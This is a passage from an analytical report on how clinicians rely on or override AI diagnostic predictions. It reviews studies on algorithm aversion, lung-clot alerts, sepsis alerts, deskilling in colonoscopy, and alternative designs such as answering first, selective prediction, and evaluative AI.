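Suppose the manufacturer claims 90% and the software makes three mistakes in her first ten checks. If she counts the claim as worth $m = 20$ cases, her estimate falls to 25/30, or 83%, but if she counts it as worth 200, her estimate falls only to 89%. A small $m$ makes sense if her patients differ from those in the manufacturer's tests.

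A person can learn little about a model's accuracy from a few cases. A model that is right 85% of the time has about an 18% chance of making at most one error in 20 cases, so a person could easily mistake it for one that is right 95% of the time.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how lay people use a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. They knew the model's stated accuracy, and partway through they also learned how accurate it had been on the cases they had just judged. Both stated and observed accuracy affected how often people switched to the model's prediction, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on observed accuracy.

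Seeing a model's accuracy figure may still change people's trust more than it improves their decisions. In an experiment described in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), accuracy information significantly raised trust but had only a modest effect on performance. In the experiment with faces, the model's accuracy figures hardly affected how people changed their answers.

### After seeing a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied what happens when people watch a model make mistakes. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's future forecasts or a person's. Before choosing, different groups watched the model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than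 in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

Lowering one's opinion of a model after it makes a mistake is reasonable. But these participants seem to have compared the model with a perfect forecaster, when the only alternative was a person who made more mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave people advice on tasks such as forecasting the popularity of songs, and labelled it as coming from an algorithm or from other people. Lay people gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

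The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants had watched the model make mistakes, while Logg's had not seen their algorithm fail and were mostly comparing it with other advisors. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose either the model or the person for all the remaining forecasts, whereas a doctor who sees a mistake can check the next few predictions more carefully.

Later reviews describe both attitudes as depending on the situation. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), aversion is stronger when a task seems subjective or the stakes are high, and letting people adjust the model's output can reduce it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that experts are often more averse than lay people. Doctors making a diagnosis are experts in a high-stakes task, which may make them averse, but they can also override each prediction, which gives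 them much of the control that reduces aversion in experiments.

### What a doctor hears afterwards

Experimenters can tell participants the right answer within minutes, but a doctor may learn it weeks later or not at all. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has pneumonia, and the doctor dismisses the prediction and sends him home. If he recovers, he may not have had pneumonia, or he may have got over it without treatment. If he gets worse, he may go to another hospital, where she may not hear about it. If she follows the prediction and he improves on antibiotics, he may have had bacterial pneumonia or a virus that was clearing up anyway.

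The feedback a doctor does get can also mislead her. Suppose she overrides 100 positive predictions of pneumonia, and 20 of those patients have it. Ten of the 20 come back, along with 4 of the 80 who don't have it. The software was right about 10 of the 14 patients she sees again, so she may conclude that it is usually right when they disagree, although it was right about only 20 of the 100. If the patients with pneumonia all go elsewhere, she doesn't learn of her mistakes and may conclude that she is always right.

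A chatbot gives her more evidence to judge it by, because she can question it and notice where its answers are weak. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that this could help people judge an advisor's competence, but that rhetoric and appeals to authority could also mislead them.

### Five years of alerts for lung clots

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed radiologists for up to five years as they worked with predictions from software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. When doctors suspect an embolism, they order a CT scan with contrast dye, and a radiologist searches hundreds of images for dark gaps in the bright vessels. A large academic health system introduced the software at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022.

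When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed a bright orange alert that previewed the key image, with a heat map over the suspicious region. Otherwise the scan kept its place in the queue and got a grey marker. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the software mostly acted as a second check while they were reading.

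The records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024, including years before the software arrived. The comparison with predictions uses 53,880 scans and 169 radiologists. On average, a radiologist agreed with 84% of positive predictions and 97% of negative ones.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret this gap as radiologists being more willing to accept negative predictions. But because clots are uncommon, a similar gap would appear even if radiologists never looked at the software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and a radiologist and a model each find 90% of the clots and wrongly flag 2% of the other patients, with unrelated errors. The radiologist would then agree with 75% of the model's positive predictions and 97% of its negative ones without seeing any of them. In the actual data, radiologists disagreed with similar numbers of each, roughly 940 positive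 predictions and 850 negative ones.

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of positive predictions in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Their disagreement with negative predictions stayed at 2% to 3%. These yearly rates are simple averages across sites, so a small hospital counts as much as a large one.

Some radiologists rejected half of the alerts, while others accepted nearly all. The 95th percentile of rejection rates fell from about 65% at the start to 30% in year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The median fell from about 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the most sceptical radiologists may have deferred too much for a while and then become more independent.

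Much of this spread could come from the small number of alerts that some radiologists saw. The 44 who used the software least read 300 scans in total, so they saw fewer than one alert each on average. The next 41 saw about four alerts each, and someone who rejects two of four has a rejection rate of 50%. The busiest quarter of radiologists read more than 75% of the scans and rejected about 16% of alerts on average, much the same as everyone else.

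Years of experience had no clear relation to how often people rejected predictions. Women rejected 11.6% of positive predictions and men rejected 18.0%, although women tend to be more averse to algorithms than men in the research that *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* reviews.

The software also recorded whether a radiologist moved the mouse over an alert's key image before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often each one did this.

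| Average share of alerts hovered over | Positive predictions rejected |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 19.1% |
| 17.8% | 12.3% |
| 26.3% | 9.1% |
| 44.5% | 19.2% |

Radiologists who rarely hovered over the previews may have ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading, and those who hovered most may have found reasons to reject the alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call these patterns "passive bypass" and "active vetting". A radiologist might also look at the preview because she already disagrees with the alert. Hovering is a rough measure of attention, since she can study the same region on the full scan without hovering over the preview.

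### Who was right about the clots

Second scans could help settle the disagreements, but of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had a prediction, only 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist and the software had disagreed about only 74 of these patients.

In 48 of these cases, the radiologist had diagnosed a clot although the software had predicted none. On the second scan, both found no clot in 54% of these 48 cases, both found one in 15%, and the same disagreement recurred in 31%. In the other 26 cases, the radiologist had rejected the software's alert. On the second scan, both found no clot in 65% of them and both found one in 31%, and the original disagreement never recurred.

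The follow-up scans can't establish that most of the radiologists' overrides were wrong in the first group and right in the second, because treatment can dissolve a clot between scans and a new one can form. Even when the radiologist and the software had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans, so a clear second scan is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong. Patients who return within a month are also unusual.

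Broader outcomes don't settle the question either. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after the software was introduced. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, which is true at one year, but 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would easily explain. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency patients, so the increase isn't good evidence against the software.

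### Learning or automation bias

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned how good the software was, or that they stopped checking. A hypothetical group of 100 alerts, 85 of them real clots, shows why we can't tell which from the rejection rate.

| | First year | Second year, after learning | Second year, with less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clots rejected | 18 | 1 | 7 |
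| False alarms accepted | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Alerts rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Right decisions | 79 | 95 | 83 |

In the last column, the radiologist accepts 60% of the alerts she would once have rejected, whether they are right or wrong. She still makes more right decisions than in her first year, because most alerts are right. But she accepts more than three times as many false alarms, and each could put a patient on blood thinners who doesn't need them. A hospital that saw only the fall from 30 to 12 could not tell which column described it.

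To separate the explanations, researchers would need an independent verdict on the scans. A panel of chest specialists could read a sample of accepted and rejected alerts from each year without seeing the software's output or the original report. If radiologists had learned, they would accept more of the correct alerts and still reject most of the wrong ones. To measure over-reliance, researchers would also need some readings made without the software. Planting errors in the software's output would be a quicker test, but a hospital could hardly do this with patients awaiting treatment.

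The timing of feedback could also help show whether radiologists change because they learn from outcomes. A radiologist who learns that a clot alert she rejected was correct has a reason to accept more alerts afterwards. If radiologists who never received such news changed just as much, learning from outcomes would be a less convincing explanation.

Other changes may have contributed, since the developer improved the interface during these years and some radiologists joined or left. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also mention that hospitals may encourage agreement with the software to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. They plan to estimate the software's effects using its staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. For now, their study is the best description of how following changed in practice, but it can't show whether the change was good for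 patients.

### When most alerts are false

The radiologists confirmed about five of every six alerts for lung clots, so they had little reason to learn to ignore them. Alerts for a rarer or less visible condition can be mostly false. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. At the cut-off they tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays, but only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

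A nurse or doctor who answers every such alert finds sepsis about one time in eight. After a few weeks, she may start closing the alerts without reading them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. In one model, the decision-maker sees the outcomes and responds less as the error rate rises. In the other, she responds less as positive predictions become more frequent, because she can act on only so many, and this could happen even if every alert were right.

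A more sensitive cut-off can lead to fewer correct responses if staff respond to a smaller share of the alerts. Suppose 100 alerts include 30 real cases and the staff respond to 80% of alerts, so they treat 24 of the 30. The hospital then lowers the cut-off and gets 300 alerts with 45 real cases. If the staff respond to only 40% of them, they treat 18 of the 45.

Clinicians often override prescribing alerts, which warn of problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. These figures are only a rough guide to how doctors treat predictions today, because they are old and such alerts typically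 come from fixed rules instead of trained models.

Nanji and colleagues also checked whether the overrides were justified, which an override rate can't show. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. Clinicians overrode both kinds more than three quarters of the time. Clinicians who dismissed alerts out of habit would usually have been right about allergies, but would have harmed patients with poor kidney function.

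### Working without the model again

Regular use may also change what a doctor can do without AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The main clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while software marks possible polyps on the video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those they performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and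 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Factors other than the software could explain the drop. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random, and that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubts that people with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits. Another study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when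 the software is on, and they may have kept looking that way in examinations without it.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

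| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well after it was removed as before. The trial is reassuring, but for the experienced doctors, the interval around the before-and-after comparison still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

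The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after doctors stop using the software. Even so, a hospital that uses the software every day could still see the effect when a network failure makes the software unavailable for an afternoon.

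Beginners may even benefit from training with the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that it improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors. Sánchez searched for research on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

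Experiments outside medicine have found signs of harm more consistently. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with their first 12 problems did better on those problems than a comparison group, but solved fewer and skipped more once the help was removed. In the first experiment, the worse performance without help may partly reflect how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but such people in the AI group could pass by submitting the AI's answers. The researchers addressed this problem in a second experiment.

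Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, let people request AI help with logic puzzles and varied what a request cost. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. People who put more independent effort into the puzzles improved more. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have differed from the others to begin with.

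The effect also depends on the form of help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help lowered students' later unaided performance, while a tutor that guided them through the work largely avoided the harm. A bare prediction is closer to the unrestricted help, because it gives the doctor an answer before she has worked one out. But students learning a method differ from specialists who have used one for decades, so these experiments are a better guide to training than to the skills of senior doctors.

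A doctor whose own reading has become weaker may also disagree with the model less often, because she no longer notices what would have made her doubt it. This is another possible explanation for the fall in rejected alerts for lung clots. To test it, a hospital would have to ask its radiologists to read some scans without the software occasionally, and compare their accuracy with what it was before the software arrived.

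## Showing the prediction later, selectively or not at all

Instead of showing every prediction as soon as the scan opens, a hospital could hold it back until the doctor has recorded her own diagnosis, or show it only when it is likely to help. It could also list several diagnoses, or leave the diagnosis out and show her the evidence. If one of these clearly works better, showing the prediction straight away is a poor default.

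### The doctor's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust it too little. Suppose a doctor working alone would put the probability of pneumonia at 30%, and the software puts it at 80%. She starts from whichever figure comes first and moves only 15 percentage points toward the other. If she answers before seeing the prediction, she ends at 45%. If she sees the prediction first, she ends at 65%. The evidence is the same in both cases, but her final estimate is above 50% only if she sees the prediction first.

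A doctor who answers before seeing the model's prediction is anchored to her own answer instead. This protects her when the prediction is wrong, but it also makes her harder to correct when she is wrong and the prediction is right. By the time she sees the prediction, she has already looked for signs that fit her diagnosis, and changing it means admitting a mistake.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, re-analysed an earlier experiment in which lay people estimated how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. People's final estimates were most accurate when they answered first and then saw an algorithm's estimate. But when a person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the final one worse about a third of the time.

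In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, using the written cases and scoring from the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, gave five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, then compared its list with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and could then revise them.

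Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first and then saw it. The interval around this difference runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the analysis first. Those who answered first had scored 75% before seeing the analysis, but a second look at the case could explain part of their gain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

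That result is weak evidence against answering first. Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians, so chance differences between the groups could be larger than if they had randomised individuals. They also planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether answering first protects physicians from a wrong diagnosis, which is the main reason for doing it.

The physician's answers also anchored the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it often failed to keep the two separate. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Lopez and colleagues found the same weakness in other language models. A hospital could avoid both kinds of anchoring by running the model on the case alone and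 hiding the result until the physician has answered.

People who answer before seeing the model's prediction can also end up agreeing with it more. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested their own diagnostic system, PULSE, which combines a language model with a search of the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormonal and metabolic cases alone and then reviewed PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

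Doctors who answered first had the right top diagnosis in 48% to 56% of cases, and those who had PULSE's output from the start had it in 45% to 62%. PULSE alone was right in 57%. Either the doctor or PULSE, but not both, was right in 6% to 15% of cases in the first group and 12% to 37% in the second.

The doctors who answered first differed from PULSE less often than the others, which suggests that committing to an answer doesn't always entrench it. On their second pass, PULSE's output may have been the only new information, and so got all their attention. Huang and colleagues think the other doctors kept more of their independence. That independence also led to errors, because those doctors were wrong where PULSE was right in 7% to 24% of cases, and right where it was wrong in only 4% to 17%. The study had few doctors and didn't report random assignment, so the differences may also come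 from who was in each group.

### Making people think before they accept

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the prediction is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Doctors used such steps long before AI, including checklists and a pause before the final diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 lay people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrate and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

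| Help | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps reduced the share of people who chose its ingredient from 64% to 48%. People given these steps still did much worse on those meals than people without AI.

Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. A 19-point gain from forcing steps on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong would by itself add almost 5 points overall. Judging from the published averages, lower accuracy when the AI was right (about 67% instead of 72%) cancelled most of that gain. The steps seem to have made people more doubtful in general but only slightly better at choosing which suggestions to doubt.

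General doubt does more harm as models improve. If an AI is right 75% of the time, a 19-point gain when it is wrong outweighs a loss of up to 6 points when it is right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a loss of just 1 point cancels the same gain.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The traffic-light ratings in the June 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1 did raise physicians' scores. Unlike a 30-second wait, those ratings gave physicians new information about each recommendation.

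### Showing only some predictions

Selective prediction relies on software, rather than the doctor, to identify unreliable predictions. The system calculates a reliability score for each prediction and shows only those above a cut-off. If the scores are accurate, the doctor never sees most of the predictions that would have misled her.

Developers often estimate the benefit of withholding some predictions by combining a doctor's unaided accuracy on the withheld cases with her accuracy with predictions on the others. This assumes that a doctor who knows the model has withheld a prediction decides just as she would if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) with 259 US clinicians who diagnosed patients in acute respiratory failure. The model scored each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive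 lung disease, and a patient could have any combination of the three or none.

Every clinician first diagnosed three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. Jabbour and colleagues chose by hand which scores to withhold, and the model was right on only about 10% of them. The results below cover those diagnoses.

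| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Diagnosed a condition that was absent | Missed a condition that was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| The misleading score | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| A message that the model deferred | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Withholding bad predictions prevented most of the damage to accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message seemed to miss more conditions than clinicians without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase that Jabbour and colleagues report as 18%. That increase could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

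Whether this matters depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Take 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, and count a false alarm as one unit of harm and a miss as four. At the rates in the table, clinicians without AI would cause 183 units of harm, those who saw the message 205, and those who saw the misleading score 219. By this measure, withholding the score is better than showing it but worse than having no model, even though accuracy is nearly the same.

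Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, although they had to pass a check on its meaning before they started. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other diagnoses.

A missing prediction can be a reason for more suspicion. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The model gives 100 patients a high score, and 90 of them have it. It gives 700 a low score, and 14 of them have it. If the software shows only these high and low scores, 46 of the 200 patients with no score shown have pneumonia. That is 23%, compared with 15% of all patients, so a doctor would be wrong to find a missing score reassuring.

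The experiment was also a best case for selective prediction, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. A real system would have to use the model's uncertainty to decide which predictions to show, so it would show some wrong predictions that had low uncertainty and withhold some correct ones.

Noti and Chen's system didn't have that advantage. Unlike ordinary selective prediction, it also took the person's own answer into account. In their experiment, 1,096 lay people each estimated the risk for 50 defendants. After each first estimate, a second model, trained on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment, predicted whether the algorithm's estimate would be better than the person's, and the system showed the algorithm's estimate only if so. Other groups saw the algorithm's estimate every time, at random, never, or exactly when it was better. That last condition is possible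 only for researchers who know the outcomes.

In the table, the score is one minus the average squared error, so higher is better. A false alarm is an estimate above 30% for a defendant who kept the terms of release, and a miss is an estimate of 30% or less for one who broke them.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
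| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Every time | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the second model chose | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Exactly when it was better | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

People scored better with selective advice than with constant advice, but the gain was small compared with the gain from having any advice. With selective advice, they did about as well as the algorithm, which scored 0.80. They did slightly better than the algorithm on a measure that doesn't square the errors. The second model was right about when to show advice 74% of the time, and the last row shows how much a better model might add.

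As in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, Noti and Chen's participants raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases. The reasons may differ, because they never had to interpret a message about a withheld prediction before answering. Most may have started with estimates that were too high, so the advice mainly lowered them. Either way, a hospital that looked only at an average score could overlook a rise in missed disease.

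People also followed advice more closely when they saw it less often. They moved 81% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate when the second model chose when to show it, compared with 32% when they saw it every time. Randomly timed advice moved them 77% of the way, so recognising well-timed advice doesn't explain the difference. Showing advice less often therefore increases both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice.

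### Several diagnoses instead of one

A list is more likely than a single answer to contain the right diagnosis. PULSE's top diagnosis was right in 47 of the 82 cases, and its list of four contained the right diagnosis in 65. In the 18 cases where the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top, seeing the whole list would have given a doctor a chance to pick it instead of seeing only a wrong answer.

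She also has more chances to pick a wrong diagnosis. To do better than the top answer without adding a diagnosis of her own, she would have to choose correctly in at least 48 of the 65 cases (74%). None of the five specialists who answered first and then reviewed PULSE's output got more than 46 of the 82 cases right, though one resident who had the output from the start got 51.

The list can vary in length. A program could add diagnoses until their probabilities add up to at least, say, 90%. If it gives pneumonia 93%, the doctor sees one diagnosis. If it gives pneumonia 60%, a lung clot 25% and heart failure 8%, she sees all three. The length then shows her how uncertain the model is, if its probabilities are calibrated.

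Google Research's *Shekoofeh Azizi*, a researcher's profile page, summarises an experiment with AMIE, a language model for diagnosis. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases, using either search engines and standard references or those resources plus AMIE. They made better lists of possible diagnoses with AMIE. AMIE's own top ten included the right diagnosis in 59% of cases, compared with 34% for unaided clinicians. The experiment didn't compare a list from AMIE with a single answer from it, so it doesn't show which format is better.

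The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues came closer to that comparison. Physicians made the best decision more often when shown one recommended treatment than when shown a few options. The options were treatments rather than diagnoses, but the result does not support the idea that people do better when given several options.

### Evidence without an answer

The most radical alternative is never to show the prediction. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* that a person who sees a recommendation has to reason backwards, from the answer to whatever might justify it. They would rather have the AI help people reason forwards, from the facts to their own answer.

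One such design is Miller's "evaluative AI", in which the program helps people form and test hypotheses but leaves the conclusion to them. A doctor might enter pneumonia and heart failure as possible diagnoses. The program would then list the findings for and against each, such as a fever that favours pneumonia and swollen ankles that favour heart failure. It would do the same for any diagnosis she added later.

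Showing a doctor a list of findings without the model's prediction makes it harder for her to accept an answer without thinking, but the model can still mislead her. If it misses a shadow on the lung, the shadow won't be on the list. And if the list has eight findings for pneumonia and one against, she can infer the model's prediction from the count.

Reicherts and colleagues describe a study by Ma and others that compared three kinds of help on a simple text classification task. People saw a recommendation, the points for and against each answer, or only the points against the answer they preferred. Each kind had strengths and weaknesses, and the recommendation wasn't always the most effective.

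They also describe an experiment in which Zhang and others studied airline pilots, who mainly struggled to bring together data from many sources and had little trouble interpreting it. One form of support therefore gathered the relevant information and highlighted constraints at nearby airports during the flight, without saying where to land. It led to less over-reliance than recommendations did. This support helped with what pilots found hard, but doctors may have different difficulties. An emergency doctor who can't tell whether a faint shadow is pneumonia needs help interpreting it, which this design doesn't provide.

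Reicherts and colleagues ran their own experiment with 21 people who chose investment funds for an imaginary cautious investor. One AI assistant recommended funds, and another asked people to write down their reasoning and then commented on it. Decisions were slightly better with the comments, while the recommendations gave people more new ideas. A small experiment on a task without a single right answer is weak evidence about diagnosis, but both results could plausibly hold there. Comments on a doctor's reasoning could expose a gap in her argument for pneumonia. If she had never thought of a lung clot, a list of diagnoses would be more likely than comments to suggest it.

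### Time, learning and preference

Most of the alternatives take longer, but few experiments measured by how much. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians spent 57 seconds more per case when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. When six participants who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded, the difference grew to 92 seconds, on top of about ten and a half minutes, and was statistically significant. Such a delay matters little for a difficult case, but waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 X-rays would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day.

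The evidence on how much time AI help saves is weak. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could pool only three studies that measured time. They found no overall difference between working with and without a language model, but the interval runs from about 4 minutes faster to 5 minutes slower with the model.

The evidence that people learn is strongest for help without a prediction. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina had lay people make choices about nutrition. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better choices than people without help, but didn't learn. The same was true of people who gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation and explanation. People who saw only the explanation, and had to work out the answer, made better choices and learned. This fits the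 mathematics experiment with the guiding tutor, and the same caution about experienced specialists applies.

Constant advice taught Noti and Chen's participants partly to imitate the algorithm, which never gave a risk of zero. People without advice chose zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who saw the algorithm's estimate every time almost stopped choosing zero, while those with selective advice kept choosing it. Selective advice also led to more first estimates that were at least as good as the algorithm's (62%, compared with 58% for constant advice). However, people's first estimates hardly improved when measured against what the defendants actually did.

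People's preferences among these designs are less clear. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants rated the forcing steps as more complex than immediate suggestions, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were too small to rule out chance. The conclusion rests mainly on correlations across participants, which could arise under any design because people who trust an AI more will also tend to follow more of its mistakes.

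Physicians didn't seem to mind answering first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 98% of those who answered first enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% of those who saw the AI's analysis first, although volunteers for an AI study probably like AI more than their colleagues do. The pilots accepted continuous support more readily than recommendations. The 21 investors split evenly between the two. Recommendations took less mental effort, which is a reason to prefer them, and a tired doctor at the end of a night shift might do the same.

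### The case for showing it at once

The strongest argument for showing the prediction is that the model may be more accurate than the doctor even on cases where its confidence is low. This argument gets stronger as models improve. Suppose a model is right on 80% of its least certain cases, and the doctor alone is right on 65% of them. If she would have followed every one of these predictions, a system that withheld them as unreliable would lead to 15 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 such cases. Withholding a prediction helps only when the doctor does better without it, and the model's uncertainty alone is not enough to determine that.

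Evidence from Everett and colleagues also supports the defence, since physicians made better final decisions when the AI's analysis came first. But the argument requires both an accurate model and a doctor who uses its predictions well, which the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did not. If she can't, the logical step is to let the model decide the case alone, where the law and the hospital allow it.

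Supporters of the default can also point out that researchers have tested the alternatives much less. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, but there are far fewer on evaluative AI, and no study in this report followed any of the alternatives through months of hospital use. That is a reason to run trials before replacing a system that works, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are worse.

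Asking doctors for their own answer before showing the prediction takes extra time. This is a good objection in an emergency, but a weaker one where the doctor would read the scan anyway. A radiologist who has to write a report can record a first impression in a few seconds. In the hospitals that used software to look for lung clots, radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived. Those hospitals could have asked for a provisional answer then with little delay, and would also have learned what their radiologists thought before seeing the prediction.
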